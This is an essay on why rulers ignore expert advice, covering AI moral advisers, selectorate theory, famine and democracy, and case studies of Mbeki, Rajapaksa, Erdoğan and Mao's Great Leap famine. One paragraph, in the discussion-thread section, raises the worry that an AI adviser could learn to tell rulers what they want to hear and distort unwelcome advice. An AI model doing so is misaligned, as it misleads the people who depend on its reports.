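Their answer depends on a distinction between two motives. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes this is the best thing she can do, and then learns that something else would be better. If she would switch, she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. If she would keep helping the poor anyway, she wants a particular thing that she believes is good, which is wanting the good *de re*. A dictator may sincerely believe that national glory is good but want it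 only *de re*, in which case proof that glory is worthless would give him no reason to stop pursuing it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people are more like this dictator. They first point out that politicians tend to choose like-minded advisers. A superintelligent adviser might put a politician's worldview into practice better than a human adviser would, but nobody would ask it whether the worldview was mistaken.

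People might let their advisers examine their values, but only within limits. They could insist that any reflection start from a particular religion, or from the overriding importance of one group of people, and never reject that starting point.

Others would see where unlimited reflection led and recoil from it. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of thought you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's. You would probably buy the present anyway. The wiser self who advises against it seems alien. An adviser could try to explain the reasoning, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

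Suppose, finally, that there are moral truths and that AI can find them. On one theory, believing that an act is wrong always makes a person less willing to do it. Someone who enjoys his way of life then has a reason not to find out whether it is wrong, much as people avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. On the other theory, a person can believe an act is wrong and be no less willing to do it. He can then learn the truth and carry on, like the many people who agree they should give more but don't.

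These arguments about what people might do are supported mostly by evidence from everyday life. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer one set of figures on whether people become more generous once they have everything they want. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could yield $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, but they give away about $50 billion a year. This is some evidence against expecting a ruler to turn to doing good once he has satisfied his other desires, though MacAskill and Moorhouse call it weak.

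### Objections and replies

Many moral disagreements rest on factual ones. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a good adviser could tell them who was right. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI would remove many such mistakes, but they doubt that agreement would follow. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Some agreement also comes from pressure. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after the US government had pressed the church to end it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may move far apart as people reflect more.

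This reply works well against the hope of a nearly perfect future, which is the essay's subject, but it is much weaker against the hope of avoiding a famine. A ruler who wants a strong army or a grand capital also needs a population that eats, so he and his critics can agree on that much without agreeing on philosophy. A commenter on the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse answered questions about the essay, made a similar point about its ambitions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the best future to a small island that a ship has to find. The commenter preferred to keep improving the ship and would settle for reaching better waters. By that standard, advice on means could do a great deal of good even if nobody ever changed the ruler's aims, provided that he believed the advice, and Bénabou's model is a reason to doubt that he always would.

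A bolder objection is that even a dictator would probably come to seek the good. In his summary of the essay, Will MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people thought one-person rule had quite a good chance of ending in a near-best future. Some of them did not believe in objective moral truth. That is odd, because without such a truth, the dictator's conclusions depend on his starting values and how he reflects on them, and nobody else has much reason to expect to like the result. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences were best. If there is an objective moral truth, the dictator may still dislike it. One-person rule also removes the remedy that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider most promising, in which the minority who want what is best bargain with everyone else.

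Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised further doubts. One asked whether greater intelligence would make people less overconfident in their moral views. The reply was that many people might still not act on the right view. Another predicted that factions would each work with their own AI system and grow further apart. The reply was that the essay does not predict that AI advice will bring everyone to the same moral views.

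In the discussion thread, Moorhouse was more hopeful. He thought it possible to trust that whatever processes guide the future will discover what is valuable, though this is harder to defend than it first appears. But he also saw a difficulty in building AI advisers. Skills are easiest to train when there are many agreed right answers, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI system might therefore learn to tell people what they want to hear. Such an adviser would distort unwelcome advice before a ruler had the chance to reject it.

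## The view that rulers listen when their power depends on results

On this view, a ruler listens to experts when he would suffer personally for being wrong. He might take their advice about weapons but reject it about grain because a lost war could remove him from power and a failed harvest could not. Neither officials' fear nor the ruler's motivated reasoning easily explains this difference.

### Who can remove the ruler

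The best-known version of this argument is selectorate theory, which *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out as a formal model. The *selectorate* is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the senior officers under a military ruler. The *winning coalition* is the smallest number of these people whose support keeps the leader in office. A leader can spend money on public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to supporters. The leader keeps whatever is left.

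In their example, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each, and they will prefer the cash. But if she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good.

Supporters who defect to a challenger also take a risk, because he can promise them anything but may leave them out when he chooses his own coalition in power. The larger the selectorate is compared with the coalition, the more easily he can replace them.

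Suppose, to use invented figures, that a ruler has a yearly budget of $1,000 and relies on ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000 people, who value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A challenger offers the ten the whole budget for one year, or $100 each, but after that each has only a one in a hundred chance of a place in the challenger's coalition. The ruler can keep them loyal by paying each about $10.10 a year, or $101 in total, which leaves him $899. If he ignores a warning and his policy halves the budget, he can still pay the $101, so he survives even if a challenger could repair the damage at once.

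A leader who needs the support of 500 of the 1,000 does best to provide the public good, which everyone would still enjoy under a new leader. Her supporters risk nothing by defecting, so she has to match the challenger's best offer. If her policy halves the budget, she can't match it and loses power.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The secure ruler keeps his job after the disaster, but he now has $399 a year to himself instead of $899. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a dictator who expects to stay in power has good reason to want a productive country, because he takes a share of what it produces. Selectorate theory therefore explains how a ruler can ignore good advice and stay in power, but not why he would want to ignore it. He needs some other motive, such as an ideology or a reluctance to admit mistakes.

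The theory's statistical support is also disputed. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found that the original tests were meant to control for democracy but in effect left it out. When Clarke and Stone put it back, most of the important findings disappeared. Coalition size may still matter, but it is hard to separate from the other features that distinguish democracies.

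### Sen on famine

The Indian economist Amartya Sen applied a similar argument to hunger. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he wrote that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Rulers do not starve in famines, he argued, but elections and a critical press put their power at risk if one occurs. Newspaper reports also give the government early information about where people are going hungry. Sen combined two explanations, since a free press both corrects distorted information and makes it politically risky to reject the truth.

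He mainly compared India and China. A famine in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, killed between two and three million people. Independent India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale, while the Great Leap famine killed tens of millions of people in China, which had no opposition and no free press.

Sen did not think democracy protected people from hunger in general. He and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's death rate in normal times was higher than China's, and that the difference added up to more deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had caused. Chronic malnutrition gets less press coverage than a famine and embarrasses ministers less, and voters seldom remove a government for it.

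Critics have found several cases that cast doubt on the claim about famines too. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated that about 130,000 more people than normal died during the drought of the early 1970s in the Indian state of Maharashtra, where the government's response is often called a success. Malawi's elected government sold nearly all of its grain reserve before the harvest failed in 2001, and estimates of the deaths that followed range from several hundred to several thousand. In 1988 perhaps 250,000 people died in southern Sudan, under an elected prime minister whose government had armed militias to raid the area.

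Sen's defenders can reply that these democracies were not functioning properly, but if a famine counts as proof of that, no famine could ever disprove Sen's claim. The Sudanese case suggests a better reply, that elections protect only people whose support the government needs. The people who starved in Sudan were on the other side of a civil war, and the prime minister did not need their votes.

### Growth when a ruler dies

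If constraints on rulers prevent serious mistakes, who leads a country should matter less in a democracy than in a dictatorship. This is hard to test, because countries often change leaders when the economy is already in trouble. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. It compares average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

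Growth changed much more than usual after these deaths. Jones and Olken estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. The figure was 2.1 points among autocrats, and the effect was strongest in countries without political parties. They detected no effect for democratic leaders. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards.

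This shows that constraints limit the influence of one person's choices, but not that constrained leaders take better advice. A parliament may block a president who never listens to anyone. Growth also did not reliably improve when autocrats died. On average, it rose by 0.4 points after their deaths and fell by 0.5 points after the deaths of elected leaders, a difference small enough to be chance. Dictators were less predictable than elected leaders, and some were good for growth.

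Even the contrast between autocrats and democrats may not hold. In *Shrinking dictators*, Easterly and Pennings (2017) noted that the study included only 22 democratic leaders, too few to rule out that democrats had an effect. They also reported that when other researchers repeated the test with a later edition of the same growth data, the result reversed, and only democrats seemed to matter. Easterly and Pennings's own estimates showed autocrats varying more in quality than democrats in one edition of the data and by the same amount in another.

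In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) then tried to measure each leader's separate contribution to growth. They borrowed a method that economists use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores, which gives a few good results little weight if scores normally vary a lot. Only about 45 of 650 leaders had an effect on growth that could be distinguished from zero, and autocrats were no more common among them than democrats. Average growth during a leader's time in office was such a poor guide to the leader's effect that assuming all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors. A ruler who judges his policies by growth can therefore mistake several lucky years for proof that his critics were wrong.

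The type of dictatorship may matter more for economic growth than dictatorship itself. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, separated autocracies in which one person or a small group holds power from those in which a party or legislature shares it. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with strong institutions and 1.37 per cent in personal ones. An extra percentage point of growth a year would make a country 64 per cent richer after fifty years. Blattman and colleagues also compared countries before and after they changed regime, allowing for earlier trends in income. Wherever they found that autocracy slowed growth, the slowdown was concentrated in personal dictatorships.

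They caution against reading too much causation into such comparisons. Their result also fits more than one explanation of why rulers go wrong. A personal dictator has few people who can punish him for a mistake, but he may also hear less of the truth and have worse advisers because he chose them for loyalty over competence.

### Dictators who start wars and lose them

War is a better test of this view than growth, since defeat is hard to mistake for bad luck. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that some dictators answer to colleagues who can remove them and are therefore nearly as careful about fighting as elected leaders. She divided dictatorships by whether the leader faced such colleagues and by whether soldiers or civilians were in charge. Civilian regimes where colleagues could remove the leader, such as China after Mao, were no more likely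 than democracies to start military disputes, while personal dictators started more of them.

Her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) also examined how the wars ended and whether the leaders kept power. According to a summary by Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, personal dictators were more likely to lose their wars and far more likely to keep power after a defeat. This is close to what the view predicts, because the rulers who could survive a lost war were the ones who took foolish risks. Weeks contrasts Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait, with the North Vietnamese leaders, who consulted widely within the party while fighting the United States.

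Some of the evidence is thin, because military juntas fought only eight of the wars she counted, and Japan fought four of those. Alex Weisiger, one of the book's reviewers, noted that most of the cautious civilian regimes were communist, so their ideology or party discipline might explain the pattern. Hein Goemans, another reviewer, suggested that the sycophants around a personal dictator might keep him from hearing news that contradicts his beliefs.

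Goemans also made the more damaging objection that a leader whose colleagues can remove him may start a war because of that threat. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's junta, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. According to several accounts that Goemans cites, the head of the navy had supported Galtieri's rise on condition that he take the islands. Of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38 per cent lost it irregularly, and most of those then faced exile, prison or death. Galtieri had reason to fear his colleagues if he did not invade, and he went to prison after losing the war. A leader who depends on other people attends to what they want, which may be unwise.

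### When the ruler's backers know him too well

*Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability* (Gilli and Li, 2021) presents a model in which a dictator can behave worse when his supporters know more about him. The model deals with what supporters know about the dictator, not with the advice he receives.

A ruler in the model is either good or bad. The bad type may be corrupt, incompetent or committed to an ideology, and he gains something from choosing the wrong policy. His backers share patronage worth *X* and can depose him in a coup, but each of them then has only a chance *φ* of a place under the next ruler. The right policy is worth *Δ* to everyone, and a new ruler will be good with probability *p*. Backers who know that their ruler is bad will depose him if

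*φ* > *X* / (*X* + *pΔ*)

If *X* and *Δ* are both 10 and *p* is a half, they will do so whenever their chance of keeping their places is better than two in three.

A bad ruler in that position will fall whatever he does, so he may as well take what he can. If his backers were less sure about him, he could win their support by choosing the right policy, and he would unless the temptation was very large. A serious threat of popular revolt can give him a reason to choose the right policy again, because the public sees only his policies.

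Gilli and Li suggest this as one reason Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and other dictators began with useful reforms and grew worse, but they do not test it against data. Their model adds to the simpler argument the condition that a ruler who could lose power must also believe that good results will save him.

### Thabo Mbeki and AIDS drugs

Elected leaders who made disastrous mistakes despite open criticism also test this view. Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in 1999, when about four million of its people had HIV. Antiretroviral drugs were already saving lives in richer countries, and a short course could greatly reduce the risk that a mother would infect her baby. That October, Mbeki told parliament that one of these drugs, AZT, was dangerously toxic. The next year he set up an advisory panel that included scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

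Mbeki had access to the opposing evidence. In July 2000 more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous". Mbeki stressed poverty as a cause of illness, distrusted the drug companies, and suspected that Western accounts of AIDS in Africa drew on racist ideas about Africans and sex. These suspicions were not absurd after apartheid, but they had no bearing on whether the drugs worked. The manufacturer of nevirapine had offered it free for five years, so money was not the main obstacle to protecting babies, but the government still limited the drug to a few pilot sites in each province.

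*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), by Pride Chigwedere and colleagues, estimates that the delay in providing treatment led to more than 330,000 deaths and to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. It compares the number of people treated between 2000 and 2005 with the number it estimates a willing government could have reached, using neighbouring Botswana and Namibia as a guide. The economist Nicoli Nattrass used the Western Cape, a South African province that provided the drugs in defiance of national policy, as her comparison. She estimated that matching its pace across the country would have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both estimates depend on how fast poorer provinces could have delivered treatment, but they are close.

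The Treatment Action Campaign sued the government over its restrictions on nevirapine, and in July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift them. The cabinet had begun to distance itself from Mbeki's doubts that spring, and in 2003 it approved a national treatment programme. Voters played little part in this change. Mbeki's party, the African National Congress, won almost 70 per cent of the vote in April 2004, and it forced him out in 2008 in a quarrel over his rival Jacob Zuma.

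### Gotabaya Rajapaksa's fertiliser ban

Gotabaya Rajapaksa won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2019 after promising to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In the spring of 2021 he abruptly banned imports of chemical fertiliser and pesticides. He said the chemicals were damaging farmers' health and pointed to a kidney disease common in some rice-growing districts. The government was also running short of foreign currency, and fertiliser imports cost several hundred million dollars a year.

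Agricultural scientists and economists objected at once. The country's association of agricultural economists forecast that rice yields would fall by about a quarter and tea yields by about a third. Farmers also expected heavy losses, and the country had far too little organic fertiliser to replace what they had been using. A leading critic, the crop scientist Buddhi Marambe, lost his advisory posts at the agriculture ministry.

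The rice harvest fell by more than forecast. It was about a third smaller in 2022 than in 2021, and Sri Lanka, which had been nearly self-sufficient in rice, had to spend scarce dollars on imports. Soaring world fertiliser prices also contributed, since the country could hardly have afforded its usual supply even without the ban. But the government had given up fertiliser for the first of the two seasons before it ran out of money to buy it.

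Farmers protested, food prices rose, and in November 2021 the government lifted the ban after about seven months. Large tax cuts in 2019 and the loss of tourism during the pandemic had also pushed Sri Lanka towards default, and it stopped paying its foreign debts in April 2022. That month Rajapaksa admitted that the fertiliser policy had been a mistake, and in July he fled the country after protesters stormed his residence.

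Rajapaksa's case is hard to reconcile with the view that rulers listen when their power is at stake. He harmed rice farmers early in his term, even though they were among his strongest supporters. The most likely explanation is that he did not believe the warnings. A leader who expects a policy to succeed won't see it as a threat to his power, even if his power depends on the result.

### Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and interest rates

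Most economists think that a central bank should raise interest rates when inflation is high, because more expensive borrowing reduces spending and supports the currency. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's president, has long argued that high rates cause inflation by raising firms' costs, and that cheap credit would bring more investment and exports. He also cited Islam's prohibition of usury. Between 2019 and 2021 he dismissed three central-bank governors, the last of them two days after the bank raised rates.

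The next governor cut the main interest rate from 19 per cent in September 2021 to 14 per cent in December, while inflation was rising. The lira lost about 44 per cent of its value against the dollar that year. Official inflation reached 85.5 per cent in October 2022. By then the government was compensating savers for any further fall in the value of their lira deposits, at great expense. War in Ukraine and high energy prices raised inflation almost everywhere, but few comparable countries had inflation close to Turkey's.

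By 2021 the Turkish government had a great deal of influence over the press, but opposition parties, business groups and foreign investors still criticised the rate cuts, and anyone could see the exchange rate.

Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023 with 52 per cent of the vote. Within weeks he appointed Mehmet Şimşek, an orthodox economist, as finance minister and replaced the central-bank governor. The bank raised its interest rate from 8.5 per cent to 50 per cent by March 2024. Inflation peaked again at 75 per cent that May, then fell to 44 per cent at the end of 2024 and 31 per cent at the end of 2025.

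The new policy has survived two political shocks. Erdoğan's party suffered a heavy defeat in local elections in March 2024, when interest rates were very high, but he kept Şimşek. In March 2025 the authorities arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival. Investors sold the lira, and the central bank spent tens of billions of dollars defending it and raised interest rates again. It later resumed cutting rates, which reached 37 per cent in January 2026. Inflation was then still about 30 per cent, against an official target of 5 per cent, so the new policy had undone only part of the damage.

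### What ended the policies

Elections prevented none of these mistakes, and in Turkey the approaching vote may have prolonged one. Raising rates in 2022 would have hurt borrowers before the election, while much of the benefit would have come later. Erdoğan instead entered the campaign with cheap credit, higher wages and earlier pensions. Voters can reward a bad policy as long as someone else lends the money to pay for it. He changed course only after the vote, when the central bank had almost run out of foreign currency.

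The policies lasted longer where their results took longer to threaten the government. Sri Lanka's ban lasted about seven months, and farmers were protesting before the ruined harvest came in. Turkey's rate cuts continued for about 21 months, until the country's reserves were nearly gone. South Africa's obstruction lasted around four years. AIDS deaths usually come years after infection, and many of the bereaved continued to vote for the party that had ended apartheid. The policy changed only because a court ruled against it and the government obeyed.

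These cases can't show how often elected leaders listen, because all three are famous examples of leaders who didn't. They do suggest that a dictator who silences his critics loses both a source of information and the judges and opponents who might stop him after he has heard the truth and rejected it. Some dictators can avoid the consequences longer than others. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that governments facing a threat of revolution were more likely to restrict freedoms if they had income from natural resources or foreign aid. Governments without such income needed their people to work and were more likely to make concessions.

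Pressure can also change a policy without changing the leader's mind. When Şimşek took over in June 2023, Erdoğan told reporters that his own view of interest rates had not changed, but that he had accepted the steps his minister wanted to take.

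## Did Mao know? The Great Leap famine

Mao Zedong faced no elections, independent courts or currency traders, so very little could force him to abandon a failing policy. The famine that followed his Great Leap Forward lasted from 1959 to 1961 and killed more people than any other in history. Scholars mostly agree that government policy caused it, but they disagree about how much Mao knew at the time. Honest reports could have saved millions of people if he did not know, but they might have changed little if he knew enough and went on anyway.

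### Counting the dead

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that estimates of *excess deaths*, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal conditions, range from 16.5 million to 45 million. The highest figure is from the historian Frank Dikötter. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011), a review of his book, puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million.

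Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about normal mortality. The archives Dikötter used give total deaths, so he had to subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway. He assumed a normal rate of about 10 per thousand a year. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, because the rate had been about 25 per thousand only a decade earlier. China had some 650 million people, so raising the assumed rate by one per thousand lowers the toll by about 650,000 for each year of famine.

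Other problems in counting the deaths have no solution. Families often did not report the deaths of infants, and nobody can know how many children would have been born, and died, without the famine. Some officials also exaggerated deaths to get lower grain quotas. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) concludes that scholars will never agree on a total.

### What Mao heard, and when

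Mao heard and rejected warnings from his colleagues before the Leap began. In 1956 the premier, Zhou Enlai, and Chen Yun, who shared responsibility for economic planning, resisted the pace of industrialisation that Mao wanted. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao attacked them at a series of conferences in 1958. He called their caution "rightist conservatism" and kept up the pressure until both men confessed to mistakes. Some cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, while enthusiasts won promotion. Zhou and Chen also wanted an industrial, socialist China, and their advice was about how to achieve it.

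News of hunger was already reaching Beijing in April 1958, when the party's central office circulated a summary of telephone reports of food shortages from 16 provinces and regions, including 795 deaths in Gansu. The summary's compilers blamed local officials for failing to discover the problem. The summary appears in a collection of archival documents that the political scientist Thomas Bernstein reviewed (Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*).

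That summer, officials began to compete by exaggerating their harvests. On 8 June a commune in Henan announced a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, when a very good field today yields about ten. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that overstated their 1958 grain output, by between 13 per cent in Jilin and 308 per cent in Shandong.

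The information reaching Beijing was distorted, and leaders there knew that some of it was false. In November the vice-premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, allowed for exaggeration but still estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. The boss in Prendergast's model makes the right allowance for flattery on average, but Mao's government discounted the reports far too little. Because it expected a surplus, it followed Mao's suggestion and planted about 10 per cent less land with grain in 1959.

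Mao nevertheless learned within months that people were starving. In October 1958 he expressed concern about 40,000 deaths in Yunnan. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) reports that he condemned officials that autumn for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognised that fear of being called rightists was driving them. He demanded remedies but would not give up the Leap. The following spring he worried about another 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. He believed the accurate information that reached him but did not accept what it implied about his policy.

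In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter criticising the excesses of the Leap and the widespread false reporting of harvests. He did not mention famine. Mao purged him, launched a harsh new campaign against rightists and revived policies that he himself had condemned the previous autumn. A lack of information cannot easily explain these decisions, because Peng had told Mao that he was receiving false reports.

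Officials now had even more reason to hide the truth. The new campaign labelled 3.65 million of them rightists, and it emerged in 1961 that 70 per cent of those labels were wrong. Grain output fell by 15 per cent in 1959, but the state took a record 39.7 per cent of the crop, or 28 per cent after selling some back to the countryside. It also exported 4.16 million tonnes, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. A few local officials did report shortages that year. Beijing expressed concern and told them to find their own solutions, and several months later they falsely replied that the problem was under control.

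In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, hunger and violence killed about 1.05 million people, or 14 per cent of the population. Local leaders covered up the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. In February 1960, according to the journalist Mark O'Neill in *'Xinyang was not the only place'*, Beijing sent two senior investigators, who by May had counted 700,000 "abnormal deaths". Mao again expressed concern that spring but did not apply enough pressure to stop the deaths. A report on Xinyang that reached him on 24 October shocked him, but he blamed class enemies who he said had taken power locally. Within a month, investigators were at work in other provinces, according to the London Review of Books' review of *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng's history of the famine.

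Mao seems to have stopped trusting official reports at this point. He asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan and became a fierce critic of the Leap. In 1961 the government took less grain from the countryside, sent millions of workers back there and began to tolerate some farming by households. It imported 5.81 million tonnes of grain, compared with 66,000 the year before. By Fan and colleagues' estimate, excess deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961. The government, which had earlier received distorted information, now had accurate information but suppressed it, publicly blaming droughts and floods and denying that there was a famine.

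### The case that Mao did not know

Fan and colleagues inferred what Mao believed in the winter of 1959 from where the grain went, because his beliefs can't be checked directly. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send out for other provinces or for export. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining grain to return to hungry villages. If both levels of government knew that a province was starving and wanted to relieve the famine, that province should have sent out less grain and returned more to its peasants.

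Fan and colleagues compared these two flows across provinces between 1954 and 1966, using harvest figures that statisticians corrected after the famine. The table gives their estimates of how much each flow changed for every tonne a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Grain sent out of the province | Grain returned to its villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | 279 kg less | 219 kg more |
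| 1956 (floods) | 292 kg less | 256 kg more |
| 1959 | No clear change | 149 kg more |
| 1960 | No clear change | 110 kg more |
| 1961 | 119 kg less | 49 kg more |

Beijing had helped flooded provinces earlier in the decade but gave stricken provinces no systematic help in the two worst years of the famine. Provincial officials were already returning extra grain to the villages. Fan and colleagues found that the worst-hit provinces, measured by deaths, had sent out more grain in 1959. They conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government did not. The central government had 16.5 million tonnes of grain in store in 1960, so it could have helped.

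Meng and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require officials to lie. They argue that the government set grain quotas in advance from past harvests, took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust quickly when a harvest failed. An earlier version of their work, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2010), illustrates this with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tonnes of food. In a normal year region A grows 225 tonnes and region B grows 150, but one year in five both harvests fall by a fifth. Average output is 360 tonnes, and the government wants everyone to eat equally well, so it plans for 120 tonnes each and takes 96 from A and 24 from B every year. In a bad year A grows 180 tonnes and keeps 84, while B grows 120 and keeps 96. Both regions have less than they need, while the city still gets 120. The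 more productive region is left with the least food, even though the government meant well and nobody deceived it.

More productive rural areas of China had higher death rates during the famine, whereas in most famines the areas that grow the least food suffer most. Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas explain between 32 and 43 per cent of the deaths. They also calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food needed to prevent mass death, so the famine must have come from unequal distribution. That explanation does not fit Sichuan, the province with the most deaths, where Bramall estimates that rural people had about 133 kg of grain each in 1959 and needed about 200 kg.

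Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were not always rigid. Between 1954 and 1962, provinces with poor harvests generally gave up less grain in every year except 1959 and 1960. In their view, the government could adjust its demands when it knew about a bad harvest, but in those two years it did not know how bad the harvests were.

### The case that he refused to learn

Fan and colleagues assume that the central government would have spared starving provinces if it had known about them. But a government that knew could have moved the grain in the same way if it cared more about feeding cities and paying for imported machinery. Fan and colleagues reply that ignoring mass death would have been political suicide for a party that relied on peasants, and that Mao knew famine had helped to bring down several dynasties. Mao did lose influence to Liu after 1962, but he was strong enough to start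 the Cultural Revolution against him four years later.

Mao also seems to have considered how much grain he could safely take. At a party conference in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, he said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop. He did not say whether that third included grain the state would later sell back. His reasoning is close to the view that rulers attend mainly to threats to their own power.

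At the same meeting Mao said it was "better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, calls this irrefutable proof that Mao knew of and condoned mass starvation. Dikötter also takes the remark literally. In *Key Arguments*, on his website, he says that the party usually took the grain knowing that peasants would starve.

Bernstein thinks Mao was exaggerating, as he did when he spoke casually about losing half the population in a nuclear war. Mao had been troubled by starvation the previous October and was again shortly after this meeting. The historian Anthony Garnaut argues that Mao was speaking figuratively about industrial projects, half of which he wanted to cut so that the rest could succeed. Bernstein suspects that the remark still encouraged subordinates to take grain that people needed to survive. A poster soon appeared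 in Shandong saying that Mao had ordered half the population to starve.

Bernstein argues, without relying on this remark, that by the spring of 1959 Mao had seen what the Leap's methods did to peasants and understood why officials used them. After Lushan, Mao restored both the methods and the pressure on officials. Bernstein concludes that Mao should have expected at least as many deaths as before, but "wilfully ignored the lessons" in pursuit of ideological and economic goals.

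This charge could hold even if Mao knew little about the following winter. Bernstein describes six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao and other leaders. In one Guizhou county, the party secretary told the police to withhold 100 letters. An official in the propaganda department who had tried to tell Mao about exaggerated harvests and mass starvation was sent to do hard labour. In Sichuan, a villager wrote a letter begging "higher authorities" to save his neighbours from starvation. The local party secretary identified him and had him savagely beaten.

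Better evidence could show whether the government was ignorant of the famine or indifferent to it. Historians could compare provinces where officials reported shortages to Beijing in 1959 with equally hungry provinces where they did not. If ignorance was the main problem, the provinces that reported shortages should have kept more of their grain. Local officials were told to find their own solutions, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem, but only a few such cases are known. In May 1960, government investigators counted 700,000 deaths in Henan, but the government did not reduce its demands on the province until October. A government that was willing to help but uninformed would have reduced them soon after the count. Knowing which reports Mao read during those five months would help most.

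The cut in farmland is better evidence of Mao's ignorance than the grain transfers, because even a government that cared nothing for peasants would have wanted their grain. But Mao proposed the cut in 1958, so it shows only that he believed that year's false harvest figures. Dikötter accepts that mistaken figures may partly explain the grain the state took that autumn. Such figures are a much weaker excuse after Lushan, when Mao knew that people had starved, that frightened officials were partly responsible and that harvest reports were unreliable, yet went on to frighten officials more. Ó Gráda's phrase "culpable ignorance" fits this well. He distinguishes it from knowingly starving millions, and notes that Mao's private doctor doubted that Mao really knew what was happening.

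### How punishment produced false reports

The fear that Mao recognised in 1958 had begun the year before. He had invited criticism of the party but was taken aback by how much he received, and in June 1957 the party began the Anti-Rightist Campaign against the critics. Nearly half a million people lost their jobs or freedom. Objecting to the state's grain policy was one of the main ways to be labelled a rightist, so officials who kept their posts learned that honest advice about grain was dangerous.

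*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) tests whether this lesson made the famine worse, using the number of people purged in each of about 1,400 counties. The average was 180. During the Leap, the state was 11 percentage points more likely to leave people with less than 165 kg of grain each, roughly the minimum for survival, in a heavily purged county (226 victims) than in a lightly purged one (55 victims). The death rate was about 8 per cent higher in the heavily purged county. Officials in such counties were also somewhat more likely to get miraculous harvests announced in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper.

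These counties might have differed in some other way that affected the famine, so He and Wu checked two earlier campaigns of repression unrelated to grain policy. Neither was associated with more deaths during the Leap, which makes it less likely that the famine was worse in some counties simply because they were more violent.

They also used a *regression discontinuity*, a method that compares places just on either side of a boundary. During the civil war of 1946–49 the Communists controlled the north before they conquered the south, and the front line moved back and forth. Counties near the line were broadly similar in population, farm output and climate, but those that came under Communist control later had almost twice as many purge victims in 1957–58. Their death rate in 1960 was also about 22 per cent higher at the line. If the line affected the famine only through the purge, the purge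 must have caused that difference.

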